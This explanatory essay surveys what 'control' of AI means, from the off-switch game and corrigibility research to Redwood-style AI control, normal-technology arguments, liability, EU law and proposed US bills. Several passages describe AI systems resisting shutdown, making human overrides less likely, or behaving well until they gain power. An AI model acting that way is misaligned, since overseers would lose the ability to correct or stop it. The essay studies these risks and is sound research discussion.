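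The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it is 99% sure that its action is good, rather than 80%, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely certain, it has nothing to gain from anyone's judgement, so even a tiny chance of error is a reason not to defer.

The human can be better off when the robot goes ahead without asking. If she errs 40% of the time and the robot is right about the action's odds, she gets 4 on average when it ignores her and 3.2 when it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where they say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The toddler is better off without control of the car, though adults might object to a machine applying the same reasoning to them.

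### What the game assumes

The robot in the game is already trying to benefit the human, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Suppose instead that the robot scores 10 whenever it acts, whether or not she benefits. If it defers to her and her judgement is perfect, it scores only 8 on average, because she stops it a fifth of the time. However good her judgement is, this robot has no reason to defer to her. The game therefore shows why an aligned machine might accept correction, but not how to control a misaligned one.

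A machine can also aim at people's good and be mistaken about what that is. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey showed that a machine may ignore a shutdown command if its model of human preferences is wrong in certain ways, and that it can fail each of the requirements for corrigibility. CIRL is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. The result is a problem because people would most want to switch off a machine when it is mistaken.

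The human must also know enough about the proposed action to judge it. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), in a later version of the model, even aligned agents may resist shutdown when the players have private information. This seems likely to matter more as AI systems come to know more than the people supervising them. The original game also has only one round, in which the human's choice is the robot's only evidence of what she wants. If the robot could learn what she wants in other ways, it would have less reason to wait for her decision.

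An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making machines as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve these problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to defer but is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose between.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a machine that is certain of its goal and expects to learn nothing from a human override. Such a machine has a reason to make an override less likely. This can be true even if its goal is human welfare, because it could reduce people's power to overrule it without harming anybody. People might formally keep a veto that they could never use. This is the completely certain robot in the off-switch game, and Russell's insistence on uncertainty is meant to prevent anyone from building it.

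### Aguirre's five requirements

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, thinks control requires much more than a machine that accepts correction. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

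Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the phrase "meaningful human control", but their definition has little in common with Aguirre's. They require a system to respond to the right human reasons and somebody to be responsible for it, while Aguirre lists powers that people must have. He also distinguishes control from alignment, which he thinks people often confuse. He argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be out of control if it thought so much faster and more deeply than people that their decisions no longer made any difference.

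He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass for everyone else. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, called the analogy "quite persuasive" in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*. In Clark's retelling, the staff mean well, but they can't keep waiting for someone who is hardly ever available, so they gradually take over the decisions.

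The analogy is a strong argument against any scheme in which people approve decisions one at a time, but a weaker one against limits they set in advance. A spending cap, for example, restricts fast employees as much as slow ones while it holds. Aguirre doubts that such limits would hold, because he sees control as a contest with a more capable opponent, which people would lose "regardless of initial constraints". He also expects competition between companies to weaken the limits.

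His view of what is possible in principle is less clear. Earlier the same year, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, called superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable", and asked how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. That can't be the whole argument, since chess players can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can easily close it. *Control Inversion* allows that a technical route to a controlled superintelligence might exist. Developers would have to prove mathematically that their systems have certain properties, and increase the systems' capability gradually and with extreme care. Aguirre thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of the industry's current priorities. So the later paper mainly makes a claim about developers' current approach, and a reader could accept that claim and still think a different approach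 could work.

The essay from earlier in the year also sets a standard of proof. In its chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre accepts powerful AI tools if people stay closely involved in what the tools do and make the key decisions. If a tool acts by itself, he wants guaranteed limits on what it can do. For him, a guarantee is a probability and "a reason to believe that number". Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. Aguirre hopes developers will be able to prove some properties outright, such as that a person can always shut a program down. When he wrote the essay, such proofs were feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

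The invented company whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day shows why he asks for the reason as well as the number. If it guaranteed no more than one serious failure in a billion actions, that would allow about one every 27 years. Nobody could check that rate by watching the agents for a few months, and the agents would probably be obsolete before anybody had enough data, so the company would need an argument about how the system works.

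### Right goals or no serious harm

Bostrom used "control" for both limiting what an AI can do and shaping its motives, but other safety researchers have come to use the word for only one of these. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, the nonprofit Redwood Research uses "AI control" to mean limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. Redwood does not expect this approach to work for arbitrarily powerful systems.

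Imagine a benevolent system that has exactly the goals people would want but that nobody can stop, and a harmless system that has bad goals but can't do serious harm. If control means that a system reliably acts in people's interests, only the benevolent system is under control. A researcher who works on AI control would say that the harmless system is under control, and would ask how anybody could be so sure of the benevolent system's goals. Aguirre wouldn't consider the benevolent system under control, because people can neither override it nor shut it down. He might not consider the harmless one under control either, unless people could also understand it and change its goals.

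The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids some of this confusion in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* by using different words. Carlsmith says people have "handled" the alignment problem if they have built superintelligent agents and avoided catastrophe, but can't safely get the main benefits of the agents' abilities. They might, for instance, be able to use the agents only for mathematical research, or only under very tight restrictions. People have "solved" the problem once they can safely get those benefits, even if the agents' motives aren't perfect. The harmless system in the example is at best a case of handling the problem. Whether anyone could keep a very capable system harmless in this way is a separate dispute.

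Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks no definition of control is both safe and desirable. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. A car with some common sense pulls over at the first safe place. A car that tries to work out what the passenger wants might guess that they need a toilet and drive on to the next rest stop. A car that decides for itself what is good for the passenger doesn't wait for orders, and takes them to the gym because exercise is healthy.

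With each version, the car takes over more of the decisions. Yampolskiy is right that emergency braking on a highway and an unwanted trip to the gym are both unattractive, but the versions in between could still be acceptable. Most people would probably be happy with the car that looks for a safe place to stop. They might also like the car that drives to the rest stop, if they could tell it when it guessed wrong. Someone who lets machines make more and more of these decisions may end up with little influence, even if every machine remains obedient. Some safety researchers study this possibility under the name "gradual disempowerment".

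Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt point out another limit of obedience in *Human Control* (2023). Even an alert operator with an obedient system has no reason to ask for a shutdown that would do more harm than good. A hospital that can't treat patients without its AI system is in this position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Citing Leveson, it concludes that control is a property of the wider arrangement of people and technology. Safety researchers who take this view have to consider the hospital as well as the AI system, including whether it has a backup and whether anybody has practised using it.

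### Is control over an AI always good?

Most of these researchers assume that people should have control over AI systems if they can get it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged this assumption in 2022, in work that Chin and colleagues discuss. He argued that self-control is usually good but control over other people is usually bad, with slavery as the extreme case. If an AI system were a person, complete control over it might be wrong, even though leaving it uncontrolled might be dangerous. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, but he thinks complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human could still be troubling because of what it would symbolise.

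Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over an AI system is enough. She added that such control isn't always wrong, even over people. Parents, teachers and employers have it, and often couldn't do their jobs without it. Its limits depend on the role. For example, a teacher may forbid smoking in class but may not choose a pupil's friends.

This answers Nyholm's objection to complete control fairly well, but it doesn't justify everything safety researchers want. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that if so, nearly all the techniques for making them safe raise disturbing ethical questions. Aguirre's five requirements include goal modification, but an employer who may set rules, overrule decisions and dismiss people still has no right to rewrite what an employee wants.

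## What do normal-technology writers mean by control?

Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" mainly to mean the power people and organisations have over what an AI system may do and what it can access. An employer has similar control over employees. It may have no right to change what they want, but it can decide who gets keys to the building, who may sign contracts and whose work a colleague must check. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay explains why they expect people to keep this control even when AI is far more advanced.

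### Capability and power

The essay's argument starts from the claim that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI system's power depends both on its capability, meaning what it could do if it had the chance, and on the chances it gets. For example, a program that can write a flawless payment instruction has no power over anyone's money until somebody connects it to a bank account.

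Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to make such connections in stages. A system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anybody trusted it with important decisions. The robot that breaks traffic laws to fetch paperclips would fail early, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

Testing in stages would catch a system that behaves badly from the start, but it might miss one that behaves well until it has enough power, which is the case *AI 2027* warns about. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem, though an important one. They point out that developers already test for it, can examine a system's internals, and can use AI to help detect it.

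Organisations also skip stages. AI Futures Project describes a company that updated a widely used chatbot without testing the change, briefly withdrew it after it had posted extremist abuse for hours, and then put it back. Millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that chatting with the public is not an important decision in their sense. That reply would not apply to another of the group's examples, the reports that officials may have used AI to work out American tariff rates in 2025. The government denied that they had.

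A very capable system might also get power by persuading people to hand it over. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits performance in both areas, and that people are already close to that limit. They are unimpressed by existing tests of AI persuasion because the participants had little to lose. In one test, the most anybody gave up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

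The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It says that somebody making this argument about forecasting in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but amateur "superforecasters", and then teams of them, later surpassed the pundits. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant a fixed number, since better polls improve everybody's forecasts and people can use AI too. Their point was that a program can win at chess by using a huge amount of computation, but doing the same adds little to a forecast.

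The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, but even if it is right, it doesn't cover people who hand over access because it suits them, as they often do. A manager who widens an agent's permissions to save an hour a day is not acting against her own interests, at least as she sees them.

### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system can't remove them by becoming more capable. A doctor who wants to leave a diagnosis to a chatbot, for instance, is subject to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. The doctor may be keener to use a better chatbot, but all of these limits would still apply.

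This explains why their essay has so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers it central to the dispute and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They replied that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are outside the systems' technical design. But they added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

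Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of laboratory research and eight of trials and approval. AI that makes the research ten times faster cuts the total to 8.2 years. AI that makes it a million times faster still leaves about eight years, however intelligent it is, because the time needed for trials and approval is an external limit.

The calculation assumes that the eight years are fixed, but the AI Futures Project doubts that such limits are fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess within hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because companies couldn't safely put unready cars on public roads. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours of driving. If so, much of the delay came from how much practice the cars needed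 on the road, which better design can reduce. The group also expects AI companies with superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape.

The words "are (and should be)" raise a further difficulty, because some external limits slow a technology down without anybody controlling it. The guide mentions air traffic control, which is stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. Nobody chose this as a safety measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show how hard institutions are to reform. A drug regulator, by contrast, can deliberately hold back a medicine until the evidence is good enough. Both slow change, but only the regulator has control in the sense of setting a goal and reliably achieving it. Showing that AI will spread slowly therefore doesn't show that people will control it.

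### Where to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor sum up the disagreement in a diagram that shows the same chain twice, from capability to power to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence try to stop power from leading to loss of control, mainly through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capability from leading to power, by limiting what systems can reach, requiring them to earn trust, and strengthening the things a hostile system might attack. They expect many of these defences to work whether a system is misaligned or a criminal is directing it.

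The diagram doesn't show which link is easier to break. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a very capable system has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and a 10% chance of gaining enough power for a catastrophe. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%, and halving either figure halves that risk. But they are probably related, because a misaligned system may try to gain power. If misaligned systems succeed half the time, the risk is 5%. Somebody who had watched only well-behaved systems might still put it at 1%, because those systems never tried to gain power.

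Both sides rely on more than one safeguard. The AI Futures Project wants both alignment and limits on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor say alignment has reduced harmful and biased output from chatbots and made it possible to sell them, but they don't think it can be the main defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also care about who holds control. They list who might control an AI system, from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy the system, and users. Somebody who fears superintelligence may want governments and a few companies to hold control, for example through a requirement for licences to build powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor usually want control to be as decentralised as possible, because they worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. If a government tightly controlled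 every AI system, its citizens might have very little control of their own.

Normal-technology writers argue that some safety measures add to the power of AI. A developer who lets a chatbot read a user's search history may help it recognize and refuse malicious requests, but also gives it access to private information. Leaving safety decisions to the AI system also adds to its power.

Normal-technology writers acknowledge that control at the lowest level also carries a risk. Making powerful models freely available would spread control widely, but if they are wrong about superintelligence, it could release a system that nobody can control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

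### The techniques and where they come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. In one, developers align a model and let it make its own safety decisions while it works. In the other, a person approves every action, and either slows the work so much that a less careful competitor wins or stops reading and approves everything. Most of the techniques Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fall between these extremes, and nearly all come from other fields.

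| Field | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Auditing and monitoring | Auditors check before deployment, and at intervals afterwards, how well a system meets its stated goals. Monitors watch it as it runs and call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly. |
| System safety | Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Engineers duplicate critical parts and verify that its actions have certain safety properties. |
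| Cybersecurity | Under "least privilege", each user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. Access controls keep it away from everything else. |
| Formal verification | Engineers prove mathematically that code does what its specification requires. They have begun to do this with code written by AI. |
| Human-computer interaction | Designers make actions reversible, so that people can undo them. |
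| Technical AI safety research | Language models judge whether proposed actions are safe. Systems learn when to refer a decision to a person. Designers make agents' activity easy to follow, and simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. |

Engineers build most of the techniques on this list, and some come from the research community that Narayanan and Kapoor argue with. It is therefore misleading to say that safety researchers believe in technical control and normal-technology writers in institutional control.

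The two kinds are often hard to separate. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. Automated trading probably played a part, and new trading circuit breakers followed. A circuit breaker is software, but somebody has to choose the threshold, make the exchanges install it and decide when trading may resume. With least privilege, too, a computer enforces the permissions, but an organisation decides who needs which ones and disciplines staff who share passwords.

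The two sides differ more clearly in what they want the techniques to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor say that technical AI safety looks unsolved only to people who expect it to guarantee that a future superintelligence will have human values. They think it has already produced a great many ideas for helping developers and operators have fewer accidents.

But a long list of ideas isn't evidence of how well any of them works. Aguirre wants a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, and the list includes neither. Nobody needs that much for an office assistant that sorts email, but for a system that could do catastrophic harm, the list is a starting point, and somebody would still have to show which combination of ideas is good enough.

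Manheim and Homewood would count one of these techniques, periodic audits, as oversight rather than control, because an auditor may have no power to stop anything.

### Supervising AI as a job

If people keep control in this way, controlling AI will be many people's job. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicted that most tasks in the future will be about specification and "AI control". Specification means saying exactly what a system should do, which is surprisingly hard. His "AI control" covers a much wider range of work than Redwood's, including routine quality checks on systems that nobody suspects of misbehaving.

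The precedent is the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour. Factory workers now watch assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns, as well as doing the work that still needs human hands. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the researcher Karen Levy, see the same change beginning for truck drivers. Besides driving, truckers keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, inspect their vehicles twice a day, guard the cargo, make repairs and handle paperwork. Levy expects machines to take over highway driving long before most of these other tasks.

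Narayanan also recalls in his slides that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton urged hospitals to stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular skill. The example suggests that jobs can last longer than the tasks that seemed to define them, but it doesn't show that radiologists still make the decisions, which is what matters for control.

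*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with factories. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that relied on their brains. The post raises the question of what people would do once machines had taken over brain work as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people would specify and supervise the work. But the techniques they list include AI models that judge actions and oversee other AI, so machines will do some of the supervising too. People might then spend less time checking the systems and more time deciding what they are for.

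Narayanan and Kapoor also expect constant pressure on companies to remove human supervisors and let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, because people are slow. They think the added risk will naturally limit this, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This holds when the company that removes the supervisor is harmed by the errors. When the harm falls on others, as it did in unsafe mines and garment factories, they agree that companies may race to cut corners until regulation makes them bear the cost.

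### Losing control without a takeover

People worried about technology getting out of control long before AI existed. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, describes three versions of the worry. One is Wiener's, that a machine may pursue a purpose people didn't really want. Those who share this worry usually ask engineers for better ways to specify, predict and limit what machines do.

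Another version concerns who has control. Adam Elkus retells a story about Jessica, a teenager with an old second-hand laptop who can't afford good security software and has no time to learn how to use the free kind. Strangers end up watching her through the laptop's camera. Elkus blames the security field, which developed to protect armies and large organisations and makes products too complicated for people like Jessica. Security experts may have their own computers well under control while she has no control over hers. On this view, the remedy is to give the people a technology affects a say in its design. This partly resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for control at the lowest level, but Jessica's case shows a weakness in that preference, because users need money, time and knowledge to exercise the control left to them.

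Elkus takes the third and gloomiest version from the political theorist Langdon Winner's book *Autonomous Technology*. People adopt a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it, and slowly arrange their lives around what it requires. Eventually they can't give it up or remember how they managed without it. The technology is "autonomous" in this sense even though it has no goals and has not overpowered anyone.

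In Elkus's small example, users get so used to working around a bug in a program that they forget it is a bug. In the large one, armies buy computer networks to become more flexible, but then generals can't resist using them to command corporals by video link. As operations speed up, analysts tell their superiors that the only way to keep pace is to hand more decisions to machines. Elkus says an observer might suspect that a hidden machine is manipulating the army for its own benefit, although there isn't one.

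Winner's worry, as Elkus describes it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account both start from the relationship between people and technology, and neither depends on an AI that schemes against people. Their conclusions are nearly opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that technology sets its own course, and they count on institutions to withhold access, change the rules or switch things off. The kind of dependence Winner worries about would erode that ability. Institutions would then be like the hospital that can't treat patients without its AI system. They would have formal powers they couldn't use, because an external limit controls a technology only as long as somebody can accept the consequences of enforcing it.

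Elkus is less gloomy than Winner, and ends by promising to explain why people have more power over their machines than they think.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, raise a different difficulty. They call AI a "social technology" and compare it with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. These simplifications create winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that nobody had to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to explain what was wrong with a system that looked so technical.

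Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI is best understood as an agent with its own goals. But Narayanan and Kapoor write about organisations keeping control as if each were a single controller, while Farrell and Shalizi see an organisation as people with competing aims who constantly adjust to one another. They mention that China's leaders promoted provincial officials partly on economic growth, so the officials learned to manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation if leaders come to rely on reports written by AI. In terms of Wiener's feedback loop, the organisation would be acting on readings that its own staff had falsified.

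AI could also make some feedback worse. An official who meets an unusual case may realise that the policy needs rethinking, whereas an algorithm tends to force the case into an existing category. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively predict that bureaucracies which use AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. So an organisation might fully control its AI systems while its leaders have only a vague idea of what the organisation is doing.

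### Refusing AI

Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about how people can control AI once they use it. Watters thinks the word "normal" makes it harder to ask whether they should use it at all. In her November 2026 talk, she argued that calling AI the latest in a long line of ordinary technologies implies that technology always moves towards progress. She drew on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America while engineers presented their work as neutral. If particular people chose automation, other people could have refused it. Watters makes a similar complaint about those who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity, because they too attribute all the agency to technology and none to humans.

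The charge is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. They explicitly reject determinism, and they write in the guide that when people hear of a new use for AI, they decide not to adopt it the vast majority of the time. But they also write there that AI is not going away and that most people won't be able to ignore it the way they can ignore cryptocurrency. In his slides, Narayanan advises governments to promote AI's spread. So their account readily allows for refusing a particular use of AI, but much less for a school or a country refusing it altogether.

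The label need not have the effect Watters fears. *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, an article for teachers of writing, recommends viewing AI as "normal technology" but says this does not mean normalising it. The article uses the label to connect AI with questions about reading and writing that the field has discussed for decades.

Still, education offers some support for her wider concern. In *Refusing Educational Technology*, Shah, He and colleagues (2026) conclude that optimism is the default in education, even among people who criticise technology for deepening inequality, and that few regard refusal as legitimate. Watters wrote in *The Right to Say "No"* (2025) that a symposium that year was the first technology event she had attended in 15 years as an education writer where the speakers treated "no" as a viable answer. A teacher whose school has already bought an AI tutor may have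 a good deal of control over how pupils use it without having had any control over whether they would use it at all.

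## How do law, liability and approval rules control a technology?

Courts, regulators and professional bodies usually control an AI system through the people who build, sell and use it, by forbidding some choices and making others expensive. Many of the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are of this kind. These limits work and fail in different ways, most of which are illustrated by a hospital program that performed badly.

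### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, offered them a tool that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the tool on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to look into about eight patients to find one real case.

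The tool had done much better in Epic's own tests. Epic reported that, given one randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without, the tool gave the patient with sepsis a higher score between 76% and 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this case in "AI as Normal Technology" to explain why people adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The case only partly supports their explanation, because hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool when Wong's team published its results. In 2022 Epic revised the tool and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Outside research and bad publicity seem to have prompted these changes, without an order from any court or regulator.

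### Who pays for the harm

Liability means that whoever is legally responsible for harm has to compensate the victims, and the prospect of paying can change what a company does beforehand. Suppose a company sells hospital software that has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. Testing it in every hospital that buys it would cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. If the company is liable for all of the harm, testing would cut the compensation it expects to pay from $200,000 a year to $50,000, saving more than the tests cost.

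If the company never pays for harm, it saves $100,000 by skipping the tests. If it pays for all the harm, the tests save it $150,000 in compensation, so it has a good reason to run them. But if only half the victims win compensation, the tests save it $75,000, which is less than they cost. Courts therefore control a company's precautions only as far as victims can prove their cases. Proof is hard to get with a tool like Epic's, because a family would have to show that an alert would have changed one patient's treatment, while the evidence against the tool comes from thousands of patients.

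How much a company pays also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a test for this, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the example, the tests cost $100,000 and would be expected to prevent $150,000 of harm, so skipping them would be negligent. A company that runs them owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability it pays for those as well, which gives it a reason to consider whether it should sell the software so widely.

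### Permission before use

An approval rule is a deployment gate. It lets a regulator keep a product off the market until the maker provides evidence that the product is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, sorts medical devices by risk and usually requires clinical evidence for the riskiest ones. For most moderate-risk devices that need review, the maker only has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

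Hospitals adopted Epic's tool without any such review. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can check the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA said in its 2022 guidance that software that raises an alarm about sepsis does not qualify for the exemption, but hospitals had already been using the tool for years.

An approved product may still fail. Epic's tool did well on Epic's data and poorly in Michigan, so a regulator who relied on the company's figures might have approved it. An AI product's performance can also change after approval, when developers update it or the patients change. The FDA now lets makers get a plan for future updates approved in advance, so that they don't have to apply again for each one, but the plan can cover only the changes they foresee.

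### Duties that follow the person

Malpractice law and professional codes apply to doctors and lawyers whatever tools they use. A medical board can restrict or revoke a doctor's licence. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers were responsible for checking what they filed, so the judge could fine them without anyone having to approve or ban ChatGPT.

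Insurance can turn the threat of a future lawsuit into a yearly premium. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to find out which customers are careless, and to charge them more or refuse to cover them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began doing this in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions were common. It inspected the boilers it insured, so a factory owner who wanted cover had to let an engineer examine the boiler.

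Insurance can make customers less careful if their premiums don't depend on how careful they are, because they no longer bear the cost of accidents. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies. A company without cover may become more careful, or it may go ahead anyway and be unable to pay the people it harms.

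### Audits and incident reports

Audits and incident reports supply the measurements in the feedback loop, but somebody else has to act on them. They suit different faults. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a fault when it happens, such as a pump delivering too much of a drug. When Epic's tool missed a case of sepsis, staff saw a patient becoming very ill, which didn't by itself suggest a software fault. Researchers found the pattern of missed cases only by going through thousands of records, which is closer to an audit.

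Auditors also have a reason to report favourably if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to record a plant as meeting a limit it had broken. The plants also polluted less. The auditors were much the same in both groups, so the difference came from their incentives.

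### European law

The EU AI Act combines most of these mechanisms. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee them. The Act calls this "human oversight", but Manheim and Homewood would count at least part of it as control because it includes the power to stop the system.

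Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. The authorities can order a provider to correct a dangerous system or take it off the market. Most breaches of the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Little of this applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duty to report incidents covers high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. But the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them or require them to restrict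 or recall a model.

The revised Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensating people harmed by defective products, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, and the maker must then rebut that presumption. Makers can also be liable for defects caused by their own updates or by failing to supply necessary security updates.

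This would help the family in the sepsis example, but only individuals can claim under the directive, for things such as injury, psychological harm and damage to private property. A business that loses money because an AI agent deleted its records would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. The directive also gives nobody the power to withdraw a product, so it controls makers only through the compensation they expect to pay.

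### The American accord and three bills

The American federal government has so far relied mostly on promises from companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

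The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company must now form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

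The accord lets a company learn more about its own models, and its board can stop a release if it dislikes what it learns. The accord gives nobody outside the company that power. The companies also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many co-signatories called voluntary transparency a step forward, but said it would go only as far as companies allowed. They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

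*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change from July, when the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

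The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations. Schiff had argued in September for putting monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) gave social media as an example of what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves.

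The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) summarises the sponsors' outline, which includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities.

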